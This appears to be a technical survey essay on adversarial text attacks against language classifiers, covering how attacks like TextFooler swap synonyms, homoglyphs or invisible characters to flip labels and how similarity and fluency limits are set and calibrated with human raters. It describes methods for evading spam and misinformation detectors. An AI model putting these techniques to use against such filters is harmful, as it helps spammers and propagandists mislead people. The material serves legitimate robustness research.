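# Setting limits on adversarial text: human judgement and automatic metrics

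## Limits on what an adversarial text may change

An adversarial text is an input altered to make a language system err, although a person would still read it as meaning the same thing. The system is usually a classifier, a program that sorts texts under labels such as positive or negative review, spam or legitimate message, and real or fake news. Researchers produce these texts with automatic search programs, called attacks, partly to learn how far they can trust a model's test scores and partly because spammers have an obvious interest in altering texts the same way. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a widely used neural language model, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is changed to "Spotless", the classifier labels the sentence negative with 100% confidence.

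The limit on alteration is the difficult part of the definition. As Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room*, the exercise is trivial without this limit: an attack could swap "amazing" for "awful", and the classifier would be right to change its label. Researchers therefore have to choose how much an attack may change. They can ask people to rate the altered texts. They can also have a program compute scores, such as the similarity of two sentences, and reject texts that score too low. A third option is to tune the program's cut-off until it accepts roughly what people accept.

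### Why text has no invisible noise

The idea comes from image recognition. An attacker adds faint noise to every pixel in a photograph of a panda, and the classifier reports a gibbon with high confidence, though a viewer still sees the same panda. Xu and colleagues write that an altered image therefore only has to fool the classifier and look like the original. If it looks like the original, it almost certainly still shows a panda.

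Text does not allow such small changes, because words are discrete and no word is one per cent away from "good". Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) write in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that in language "all changes are perceptible", and that replacing a single word can drastically alter a document's meaning. Adding "not" reverses a sentence, and changing "good" to "tolerable" may reverse a review's sentiment while leaving it looking almost the same. Xu and colleagues therefore also require the altered text to read fluently and keep its original label, two criteria that image researchers could ignore.

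At best, an attack on text makes changes that readers can see but that make no difference to them. In one example from Alzantot and colleagues, a reviewer complains of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors. The attack replaces the three uses of "terrible" with "horrific", "horrific" and "horrifying", and makes two smaller swaps further on. The classifier's label changes from negative (78% confidence) to positive (about 60%). A reader comparing the two versions can spot the edits but would still consider the second a negative review.

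The exception is an edit that changes the character codes a computer reads but not the shapes a person sees. An attacker can insert zero-width characters, or replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks identical. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested whether these tricks work outside the laboratory by sending ten messages of each type to an Android phone and an iPhone. Both the invisible and the look-alike characters arrived intact and displayed normally, but control characters that reverse the display order of text did not survive message composition. The comparison with image noise holds for invisible and look-alike characters. It does not hold for changes of wording, although the same vocabulary is still used for them. For example, *LBA* (2026), which describes an attack by synonym substitution, defines adversarial texts as "imperceptible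 to humans" but measures their quality by the share of words changed, similarity and fluency, none of which shows whether a person can see the change.

### The formal frame

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, proposed a common definition because earlier attacks each had their own. Let F be the model, a function from inputs to outputs, and let x be an input that F handles correctly. An attack searches for an altered input x_adv. A goal function G(F, x_adv) is true when the model has erred in the way the attacker wants. In classification that usually means any wrong label, or one particular wrong label; in translation it might mean that every word of the output changes. Alongside the goal stand constraints C₁ to Cₙ, each a yes-or-no test on the pair of texts. The attack succeeds when

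G(F, x_adv) is true, and Cᵢ(x, x_adv) is true for every i from 1 to n.

Only the goal involves the model F. The constraints depend only on the original and altered texts, so researchers can keep them fixed when they change the model or search method. An altered text must satisfy every constraint, so adding one can only shrink the set of texts that an attack may return.

Salman and colleagues still use this approach, limiting their visible edits with three constraints that must all hold. The attack may change only words from a list of 500 frequent spam keywords, may alter at most one character in each, and may not change web links, email addresses or phone numbers. The third constraint makes sense for spam in particular, since a spammer earns nothing from a message with a broken link.

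Morris and colleagues sort constraints on text into four kinds. The table illustrates them with an invented sentence, "The train to Leeds leaves at nine."

| Constraint | What it demands | An alteration that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | The train to Leeds leaves at ten. |
| Grammaticality | The alteration adds no grammatical errors | The train to Leeds leave at nine. |
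| Overlap | Few characters differ | Th3 trrain too Leedz leevs att n1ne. |
| Non-suspicion | The text looks unmodified | The train unto Leeds leaves at nine. |

The kinds overlap, since the misspelt sentence would also make a reader suspicious, but none of them covers the others. The sentence with "ten" is fluent, raises no suspicion and is spelt much like the original, but it changes the meaning enough to make a traveller miss the train.

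Morris and colleagues collected film reviews in which TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for synonyms, broke these constraints. It changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", which alters the meaning. It changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick", which is ungrammatical. It also changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which is grammatical, but few reviewers would write it.

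Which constraints matter depends on who is attacking and why. A plagiarist trying to evade a plagiarism checker needs the paper to stay grammatical. A sentence that passes in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic article. People who download a pirated document know that someone has tampered with it and do not care as long as the content is intact, so the non-suspicion constraint does not apply. Attacks that misspell words drop the grammaticality constraint, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences drop the overlap constraint.

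Some researchers allow only the smallest edits because the semantic constraint is so hard to enforce. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It calls the definition of a valid threat model for text "a great challenge" and considers only character-level attacks. But changing one character can turn one word into another, and an image generator will then draw a different object, so the study adds semantic constraints to its character edits too.

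### Meaning, label and suspicion

Researchers ask readers three questions about an altered text, and the answers can differ. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked all three in one questionnaire, which makes the differences easy to see.

For meaning preservation, readers saw the original and altered texts together and rated whether the altered text preserved the original's meaning, on a four-step scale from "No" to "Yes". For validity, readers saw a single text and called it positive or negative, and the researchers compared the answer with the label in the dataset. For suspicion, readers again saw a single text and marked it as written by a human or altered by a computer.

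In most tasks, validity is a weaker requirement than meaning preservation. Suppose a diner writes "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us", and an attack changes "soup" to "steak". Every reader would still call the review negative, so the altered text is valid, even though it reports something that did not happen. This error hardly matters for a sentiment classifier, but it matters a good deal for a system that extracts complaints about particular dishes.

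An edit can also change the correct label while preserving the meaning. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that labels passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with its synonym "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label to Early Modern English, so a model that changes its prediction has not made a mistake.

Whether a word swap is valid therefore depends on the task. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, gives an example from textual entailment, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running, but changing "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence changes the right label from "entailment" to "neutral". The same swap in a film review's description of its young lead would not change the review's sentiment.

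Suspicion is independent of both. "The train to Leeds leaves at ten" raises no suspicion even though it is false, while "unto Leeds" raises plenty even though it is true. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that adversarial text meant to work on people must be both valid and unsuspicious, because hate speech fails if readers no longer find it hateful, and strange English makes readers suspect a phishing email. The argument is weaker when no person reads the text.

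(The word "valid" needs care in this literature. Jin and colleagues call an adversarial example valid when it fools the model and passes their similarity test, with no reader involved.)

### The basic measures

An attack may try hundreds of alterations of a single text, so readers cannot judge each one while it runs. Attacks instead rely on scores that a program can compute. They turn each score into a constraint by setting a threshold, the value that separates accepted alterations from rejected ones.

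Cosine similarity is the usual stand-in for meaning. A neural encoder turns a word or a sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, and places texts of related meaning in similar directions. For two vectors u and v the score is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Some researchers measure the straight-line distance instead. For vectors of length 1 the two carry the same information, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, but the numbers differ and are easy to confuse. Alzantot and colleagues report a maximum distance of 0.5 between a word and its replacement, which would correspond to a cosine of 0.875. Morris and colleagues put the same attack's threshold at 0.75, which is the cosine one gets if 0.5 is the squared distance.

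Edit distance, commonly the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It suits attacks that misspell words, but it does not measure changes in meaning. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" takes five edits, while inserting "not" and a space takes four. A limit of four edits would therefore forbid the harmless swap but allow the negation.

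Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. If the model gives each word wᵢ the probability p(wᵢ) in view of the words before it, a text of n words has the perplexity

exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ) ).

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Researchers take low values as a sign of fluency. Xu and colleagues use a related measure, the log-probability of the sentence adjusted for its length. They compare the altered text's score with the original's so that they don't penalize an attack for clumsiness already in the original.

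Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an altered text that fools the model and meets the attack's own constraints. Another common figure, accuracy after attack, is the share of all inputs that the model still labels correctly. Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack succeeds on 81 of those 90. The success rate is 90%, and accuracy after attack is 9%. Neither figure is very informative unless the reader knows the constraints. Alzantot and colleagues let their attack change at most 20% of the words in a film review and counted anything beyond that as a failure. They note that a higher cap would have raised the success rate and lowered the average quality of the altered reviews.

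### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler shows where such thresholds enter. The attacker cannot look inside the model and can only submit texts and read off the labels and confidence scores. Jin and colleagues require an altered text X_adv that satisfies

F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε,

where Sim is a similarity score and ε is the threshold.

The attack first ranks the words by importance. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the attack also adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the word's score, so the word ranks higher still. It then discards stop words such as "the" and "when", since replacing them tends to break the grammar. In "Perfect performance by the actor", "perfect" would probably rank at or near the top.

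Starting with the top-ranked word, the attack gathers up to 50 replacement candidates, which are the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors. These vectors have been "counter-fitted", or adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. (Ordinary word vectors often put "good" close to "bad" because they appear in the same contexts.) Only neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7 to the original word qualify. A part-of-speech filter then removes candidates of the wrong grammatical class.

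The attack inserts each surviving candidate into the sentence. A neural network called the Universal Sentence Encoder turns the sentences before and after the swap into vectors, and the attack keeps only the candidates whose similarity score exceeds ε. It then submits the modified sentences to the model. If any of them flip the label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original sentence and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words before the label flips.

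The 50 neighbours, the word threshold of 0.7 and the sentence threshold ε limit how much the text may change. Jin and colleagues chose the first two by trial to balance having enough candidates with staying close to the original meaning. More neighbours or a lower word threshold would give the attack more candidates but reduce similarity.

The released version of TextFooler applied different limits from those intended. TextAttack, a software library that reimplements TextFooler and many other attacks, sets the word threshold at 0.5 because, according to a comment in the code, the released version used that value instead of the paper's 0.7. The sentence threshold was meant to be a minimum of 0.5 on an angular similarity score, 1 − θ/π, but the original code mistakenly omitted the division by π. The correct formula would have allowed any sentence up to a right angle away from its predecessor,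 which is hardly a limit. The error reduced the largest permissible angle to half a radian, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack reproduces this limit by using the correct formula with a threshold of 0.84.

Two other settings in the same code matter as much as the number. The program compares each candidate with the text as it stood just before the latest swap, rather than with the original, so every replacement can pass the check even as the text drifts far from the original. The program also skips the sentence check for any text shorter than 15 words, such as "Spotless performance by the actor".

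### Who sets the number

Some later attacks keep most of these methods. *PivotAttack* (2026) draws its candidates from the same counter-fitted vectors, prefers the replacement with the highest sentence cosine similarity, and caps the share of words it may change. Others drop some of the limits. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, impose no constraint on part of speech or semantic similarity, and report similarity and the share of changed words only afterwards. In their best case, the attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE, an older attack with a sentence-similarity threshold, cut it to 27.6%. Their attack also changed just under twice as many words as the attacks they compared it with. The two accuracy figures don't show how much of the gain comes from a better search and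 how much from the looser limits.

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, states the limit in its most general form, requiring that some proxy for the distance between the original and adversarial texts not exceed ε, the "maximum imperceptibility threshold". Despite the name, such a threshold may not come from measuring human perception. In TextFooler, the corresponding value resulted from its authors' choice and a π missing from the similarity calculation. Morris and colleagues hold that only human evaluation can show at what score people generally agree that the meaning is preserved, and that attacks should set their thresholds accordingly. But raters disagree with one another, their answers may depend on how the question is worded, and a score that tracks their judgement on one kind of text may not track it on another. It is therefore unclear who or what should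 set the threshold.

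## How automatic measures are combined into a limit

Most attacks compute at least two scores for each altered text, usually one for meaning and one for fluency. These scores often disagree, so a designer needs a rule for combining them into a limit. The designer can set a separate threshold for each score, take a weighted sum, multiply the scores, or compare the damage to the input with the damage to the model's output. Different rules can lead to different choices of text from the same scores.

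Suppose an attack has found three versions of a sentence that all fool the classifier, and a program has scored each from 0 to 1 for similarity to the original and for fluency. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Similarity | Fluency | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Product | Thresholds 0.85 and 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.859 | **0.933** | 0.582 | rejected |
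| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | **0.875** | 0.845 | 0.815 | **0.760** | rejected |
| C | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.865 | **0.871** | 0.877 | 0.748 | **accepted** |

A stays close to the original but reads badly, B reads well but strays from the original, and C is decent on both counts. B scores highest with equal weights and also with the product. C scores highest if the weight on similarity is between about 0.56 and 0.74, and A does if the weight is higher. Only C passes the thresholds.

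Unlike the other rules in the table, thresholds can accept all three candidates or none. A sum or a product only ranks the candidates, so one is always chosen, even if all three are bad sentences, unless the designer adds a cut-off for the total.

### Separate thresholds

The commonest rule accepts an altered text x′ only if

s₁(x, x′) ≥ t₁ and s₂(x, x′) ≥ t₂, and so on for every score.

TextFooler combines tests of word similarity, part of speech and sentence similarity. Each test can reject substitutions that the others allow. When Jin and colleagues switched off the sentence similarity test, the attack replaced "place" with "mise" and "expressive" with "diction". With the test on, it used "spot" and "affective" instead.

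Kuleshov, Thakoor and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, bounded meaning and fluency together:

‖v − v′‖ < γ₁ and |log P(x′) − log P(x)| < γ₂.

Here v and v′ are the averages of the word vectors in the two texts. P is the probability that a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, gives to a whole text. The second bound is meant to exclude scrambled text, which the first bound allows because reordering the words doesn't change their average.

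They set γ₁ to 0.2 and γ₂ to 2 nats (units of natural logarithm), so the altered text could be at most e² (about 7.4) times more or less probable than the original. They trained the language model on each task's own data, so that it measured how much a text looked like a film review or a news story. They compared the altered text with the original so that a badly written review could stay badly written. They chose the settings by hand to find a reasonable trade-off between the attack's strength and the coherence of its output. For spam, one of their three tasks, they removed the fluency limit by setting γ₂ to infinity, because spam messages were often so malformed that the language model was no help.

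A text could pass both tests and still change the original meaning. In one such case, "isis claim responsibility for shooting" became "isis claim responsibility for filming".

The advantage of separate thresholds is that a high score on one measure cannot make up for a low score on another, so even a very fluent sentence still has to be similar enough. The disadvantage is that they treat near misses and large misses the same, so with a threshold of 0.85, a candidate scoring 0.849 fails just as one scoring 0.2 does.

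TextFooler checks each new version only against the one before it, so small permitted changes can add up. The released code allowed each swap to turn the sentence vector by at most half a radian, so three permitted swaps could in the worst case turn it by 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees. The cosine similarity between the first and last texts would then be 0.07.

### Weighted sums

Some attacks cannot use thresholds during the search. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, give every position in the text a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjust those probabilities by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes in whichever direction lowers a loss. This needs a loss that varies smoothly. A yes-or-no test is flat on either side of its edge, so it offers no direction to follow. Their attack, GBDA, minimises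 this sum instead (on average over sampled texts):

margin loss + λ_lm · NLL(x′) + λ_sim · (1 − BERTScore(x, x′)).

The margin loss falls to zero once the model scores a wrong label above the correct one by a set margin. After that, the attack can lower the total only by improving fluency or similarity. NLL is the negative log-probability of the altered text under a language model. BERTScore pairs each token (a word or piece of a word) in the original with the token in the altered text that is most similar in context, then averages the similarities, giving rare tokens more weight.

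Guo and colleagues set the fluency weight to 1 and chose the similarity weight from the range 20 to 200 by cross-validation on held-out data. The two terms have different units, so the ratio of the weights doesn't show how much more they cared about similarity. A substantial edit might lower BERTScore from 1 to 0.95. At a similarity weight of 100, that adds 5 points to the penalty, as does an edit that makes the text e⁵, or about 150, times less probable. In the published formula, NLL is also a sum over tokens, so it grows with the length of the text while the similarity term does not. Weights tuned on short reviews would therefore balance fluency and similarity differently on long articles.

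The fluency term clearly makes the text more readable, but it doesn't keep it accurate. Without the term, a news item headed "Turkey a step closer to Brussels" became "Turkey a step closer to Uber Thecom Commission". With it, the attack produced readable but false text about accession talks with Barcelona. In an entailment example, GBDA changed "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value". The model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, but the correct answer arguably changed too, since the first sentence of the pair mentions official limits "where available".

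The sum allows such a change if it lowers the loss enough. After the search, GBDA samples texts and stops at the first one that fools the model, without checking similarity again. Guo and colleagues note that the samples could be filtered at this stage, but they did not filter them. They report average sentence cosines above 0.8 in most settings, but an individual text can still score lower. An attack could easily use weights during the search and then reject texts that fail set thresholds.

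### When a weight amounts to a threshold

Guo and colleagues write the attacker's problem in both forms. Let ℓ be the loss that falls as the model errs, and let ρ measure how much the altered text differs from the original. The threshold form is

minimise ℓ(x′) subject to ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

and the weighted form is

minimise ℓ(x′) + λ · ρ(x, x′).

In optimisation theory λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The attack makes a further change only if the change lowers the loss by more than λ for each unit of difference it adds.

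Every weight corresponds to some threshold. Suppose x* has the lowest weighted total and differs from the original by ρ*. Then x* also solves the threshold problem with ε = ρ*. If another text differed from the original by no more than ρ* and had a lower loss, its weighted total would be lower too, which contradicts the choice of x*. This argument works for text as well as images.

Conversely, turning a threshold into a weight that gives the same answer generally requires convexity (and some mild technical conditions). Convexity roughly means that between any two options there is a third at least as good as their average. Sentences don't meet this condition, because there is no sentence halfway between "a terrible film" and "a horrific film".

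Replacing C with a candidate D, which scores 0.88 for similarity and 0.78 for fluency, shows the failure. Thresholds of 0.85 and 0.75 accept only D. But no choice of weights ranks D first, because D beats B only if the weight on similarity is above 0.68 and beats A only if that weight is below 0.667. On a graph of the two scores, D lies just below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can only find points on the outer edge. GBDA partly avoids the gaps between sentences by searching over probabilities, where blends exist, but it must still return an actual sentence, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

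I think a more practical difference is easy to overlook: the threshold that matches a given weight changes from one input to the next.

Fixing the penalty weight λ sets how much each word change must lower the loss, but the total amount of change still varies from text to text. When the model is barely confident, one mild swap may flip the label and end the attack, whereas when it is very confident, the attack can keep changing words as long as each change lowers the loss enough.

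### Products

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, built a benchmark called BODEGA for attacks on classifiers that detect propaganda, rumours, false claims and hyperpartisan news. They doubted that anyone could pick a sensible threshold for such material, and asked how many words one can swap in a real news piece before it loses credibility. They therefore set no minimum similarity. Every altered text that fools the classifier counts, and its quality decides how much:

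BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score.

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 otherwise. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how closely a sentence matches a reference sentence. The character score is edit distance turned into a similarity,

1 − Lev(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|),

where Lev is the Levenshtein distance and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the texts in characters. The benchmark averages the result over all attacked texts, with failures counting as zero.

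A low factor does more harm in a product than in a sum. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 add up to the same total as 0.9 and 0.1, but their products are 0.25 and 0.09. (Taking logarithms turns the product into an equally weighted sum of logarithms, so the weights haven't gone away. They are just all equal to 1.)

The character score biases the benchmark towards small edits. Changing "terrible" to "horrific" takes five character edits, so in a 40-character sentence it caps the score at 0.875 even if BLEURT measures no change in meaning. Swapping one letter for a look-alike lowers the score by only 0.025. Przybyła and colleagues included the factor to account for visual tricks such as writing "call" as "ca||", but it also lowers the score of a faithful paraphrase.

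Averaging also makes the combined score ambiguous. An attack that fools the classifier every time with scores of 0.7 and 0.8 averages 0.56, about the same as one that succeeds on 60% of texts with both scores at 0.97. Anyone who needs the meaning preserved would prefer the second attack, so the separate figures, which the benchmark also reports, are worth reading.

In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) had language models rephrase passages. They then split each rephrasing into small changes and applied these a few at a time, because whole rephrasings contained many modifications. A good adversarial example may differ from the original by a single word. They used the BODEGA score to choose the language model, but used human annotators for the final comparison because automatic measures had matched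 human judgement poorly in an earlier shared task.

### Weighing the input against the output

Translation has no label to flip, and changing the input should change the output somewhat. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, give the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A good translator should translate the two sentences differently, so an attack should get no credit for that difference. Under their criterion, an attack succeeds only if the translation loses more meaning than the source does.

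Let s_src be the similarity between the original and altered source sentences, from 0 to 1. Let s_tgt be the similarity between a translation and a human reference translation, measured before and after the attack. The relative loss in the output is

d_tgt = (s_tgt before − s_tgt after) / s_tgt before,

or zero if the translation did not get worse. The attack succeeds when

S = s_src + d_tgt > 1,

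which is the same as d_tgt > 1 − s_src. Suppose an edit leaves the source at 0.85 and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.45. The output has lost 25% of its quality and the source 15%, so S is 1.10 and the attack succeeds. If the edit had left the source at only 0.70, S would be 0.95 and it would fail.

Michel and colleagues tested three attacks that replace words. The first allowed any replacement, the second only near neighbours of the original word in the model's own word vectors, and the third only rearrangements of the original word's letters. Against a word-based French-to-English system, the unrestricted attack lowered translation quality by 25.6% on average and left source similarity at 74.3%, so S was 0.999, just short of success. The letter-rearranging attack lowered quality slightly less, by 23.6%, but kept source similarity at 86.6%, so S was 1.10. The near-neighbour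 attack reached only 0.93.

That ranking depends partly on the similarity measure, chrF, which counts shared character sequences. A misspelt word shares many sequences with the original, while a true synonym may share none.

S adds source similarity and output loss with equal, fixed weights and requires the sum to exceed 1, so the criterion has no fixed cut-off for similarity alone. It accepts an edit that ruins the source if the edit damages the output even more. For example, a source similarity of 0.3 and an output loss of 0.8 give 1.1. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both parts and using S only where a single number is necessary. They also say the cut-off needs adapting for classifiers. A flipped label counts as a total loss, so d_tgt is 1 and any source similarity above zero would meet the cut-off of 1.

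### Scoring fluency

A similarity score can fail to detect broken English. Xu and colleagues compared attacks on a classifier of short Yelp reviews, at settings where each attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by a few points. DeepFool, which shifts word vectors and then looks up the nearest real words, tended to produce incoherent sentences. HotFlip replaced a single word. Yet DeepFool scored slightly higher on sentence-encoder similarity, with 68.8 out of 100 to HotFlip's 67.3. On word overlap, DeepFool scored 16.0 and HotFlip 92.7.

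Fluency scores need some care with length. Every additional word lowers the probability of a sentence, so raw log-probability favours short texts. Xu and colleagues divide it by a factor that grows with the number of words |s|:

acceptability(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / (5 + 1))^0.8.

P comes from XLNet, a general-purpose language model. The formula only partly corrects for sentence length. Suppose a 20-word sentence has a log-probability of −80 and a 40-word sentence has −160, so that both average −4 per word. The formula gives them scores of −25.5 and −31.9. The longer sentence's score is still 25% further below zero, compared with 100% for its raw log-probability.

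They had first tried a more direct method, a BERT model trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. It rated word salad from one of the attacks as very acceptable. They took this as a sign that such trained models are brittle, and switched to sentence probabilities. A probable sentence may still be false, as the talks with Barcelona show.

### How length hides a change

Changing one digit of the date in a 200-character notice can make it give the wrong day. The edit distance is only 1, so the character score is still 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. In a 2,000-character notice, the same error would score 0.9995. Kuleshov and colleagues saw such errors in their own output, where "Monday, March 16" had become a Thursday.

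Any score that averages over a text can stay high even when one sentence scores very low. BODEGA splits longer texts into sentences, pairs each with its counterpart and averages the BLEURT scores. If one sentence in twenty drops to 0.2 and the others stay at 1, the average is 0.96.

The vector bound used by Kuleshov and colleagues becomes much looser as texts get longer. Replacing one word in a text of n words moves the average vector by the distance between the two words' vectors, divided by n. Two word vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so in any text of more than ten words, a single swap moves the average by less than the limit of 0.2, whatever the new word is. If each new word has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with the word it replaces, the attack can replace a quarter of the words before the bound has any effect. Their log-probability bound, by contrast, applies to the whole text,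 so the limit is 2 nats for both a tweet and an article.

Jin and colleagues found that average sentence similarity fell almost in a straight line as the share of changed words rose, with r² values of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for entailment (1 would be a perfect fit). They concluded that both are useful measures of alteration. The close fit could also mean that the sentence encoder's averages add little information beyond a count of changed words.

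A program can reduce the dilution by comparing less text. TextAttack's version of TextFooler compares only a 15-word window, so a swap in a 200-word review counts as one word in 15. This still won't reliably catch a wrong date, but a ban on changing dates will. Salman and colleagues used a similar rule to protect phone numbers and links in their spam experiment.

### The same number, different limits

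A threshold means little without its unit. For vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.2 and a distance of 0.447. The table converts a few limits between the common scales.

| Cosine | Angle θ | Distance | Squared distance | Angular similarity, 1 − θ/π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 11.5° | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0.936 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.447 | 0.200 | 0.856 |
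| 0.878 | 28.6° | 0.495 | 0.245 | 0.841 |
| 0.70 | 45.6° | 0.775 | 0.600 | 0.747 |
| 0.50 | 60.0° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.667 |

A limit of 0.2 is strict for a distance but much looser for a squared distance. TextFooler's sentence threshold of 0.5 became a limit of 28.6 degrees because of a missing π. As a cosine threshold, 0.5 would have allowed 60 degrees. TextAttack gives the same 28.6-degree limit as 0.84, which is arithmetically right and corresponds to a cosine of 0.878, but a programmer who used 0.84 as a cosine threshold would allow nearly 33 degrees.

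The same doubt may extend to published results. Jin and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.57 for their attack, TextFooler, on BERT with news articles. They describe the score as a cosine, which would mean an angle of 55 degrees, but the angle would be about 25 degrees if they computed the average with the same faulty function as the threshold. Guo and colleagues list 0.57 for TextFooler as a cosine, beside 0.69 for their own attack.

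Changing the model behind a score also changes the limit. TextAttack's version of the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues keeps the fluency bound at 2 but computes it with GPT-2, a much larger language model, instead of a trigram model trained on the task, so it may reject different sentences. Similarly, when Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's sentence threshold, they also replaced the sentence encoder, so their threshold can't be assumed to set the same limit with the old encoder. TextAttack's version of the Kuleshov attack also defines success differently. The original tries to raise the wrong label's score to 0.7, whereas TextAttack's version stops when the right label's score falls below 0.7. With two labels, it would therefore count a classifier that is 65% sure of the right answer as fooled.

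### Limits inside a training reward

Most attacks search afresh for each text. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, instead trained a paraphrasing model to write adversarial texts directly, by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a numerical reward. Their reward is

r = max(0, min(α, η · δ · V)).

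V is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label, η scales it and α caps it. The factor δ is 1 if the text meets every constraint and 0 if it fails any, so a text that narrowly misses one threshold scores no higher than gibberish. A separate weighted penalty keeps the model close to the paraphraser it started from. The method combines thresholds, a product and a weighted sum.

Roth and colleagues began with three thresholds. The cosine similarity between sentence vectors had to be at least 0.8, a second model's estimated probability of a contradiction had to be below 0.2, and a third model's estimated probability that the sentence was acceptable English had to be at least 0.5. The paraphraser met these thresholds in unintended ways, by writing very short sentences and by softening reviews with "nonetheless" at the end. After some trial and error, the researchers added a rule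 that the lengths must be within 30 characters of each other and another against such linking phrases. They did not add rules against other flaws, including inserted phone numbers, repeated phrases and "fails to fail".

Some outputs that met all five constraints were still wrong. The sentence "The net sales decreased to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59.9 million" became "Net sales were limited to EUR 49.8 million from EUR 59."

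In a small check on financial news, human readers judged that 59% of the trained model's adversarial texts kept their original label, compared with 50% for the strongest rival attack. The figure was 100% for the paraphraser before training, but its attacks succeeded far less often. All three had to meet the same constraints, so how far one can trust a limit seems to depend on how hard the attack searches for texts that pass it. Roth and colleagues suggest building human preferences into the reward.

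## Setting the threshold from human ratings

Designers often choose a threshold by checking how it affects their attack's success rate. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a group of language models that rewrite sentences to fool a classifier. One of the models scores each rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and the researchers picked the cut-off to balance similarity against attack success. A low success rate then becomes a reason to loosen the limit, although the limit should define which rewrites count as successes.

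Another option is to check the threshold against a stricter program. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an attack alters a question until a language model hallucinates. The search keeps alterations above a minimum cosine similarity, and a second program then accepts one only if the original and altered questions each imply the other. With the minimum at 0.75, the search always found an alteration that caused a hallucination, but the second program rejected 93% of these alterations. At 0.80 it rejected 86%. At 0.99 the search succeeded less often, but the second program accepted a much larger share of the results. The share accepted is a better basis for a threshold than the search's success rate, but a reader might still disagree with both programs.

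Morris and colleagues first decided what rating readers should give an acceptable text, then tightened TextFooler's limits until its output got that rating.

### The calibration procedure

They recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only workers who had completed more than 5,000 tasks and had a success rate above 99%. The procedure had four steps, which another team could repeat with a different attack.

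1. Fix the question and the pass mark. Raters saw the original and altered texts side by side, in random order, with the changed characters highlighted. They said how far they agreed that "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A text passes if its average rating is at least 4, which stands for "agree".
2. Set the word threshold. Raters saw pairs of single words and judged whether replacing the first with the second would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. The researchers grouped the pairs by cosine similarity, in steps of 0.02, and looked at the average answer in each group. They chose 0.9.
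3. Set the sentence threshold. With the word threshold fixed at 0.9, they ran the attack at minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. They took 100 altered texts from each run and collected ten ratings for each text. On average, raters agreed that the texts from the 0.98 run preserved the meaning.
4. Run the attack with both thresholds and have people rate the results.

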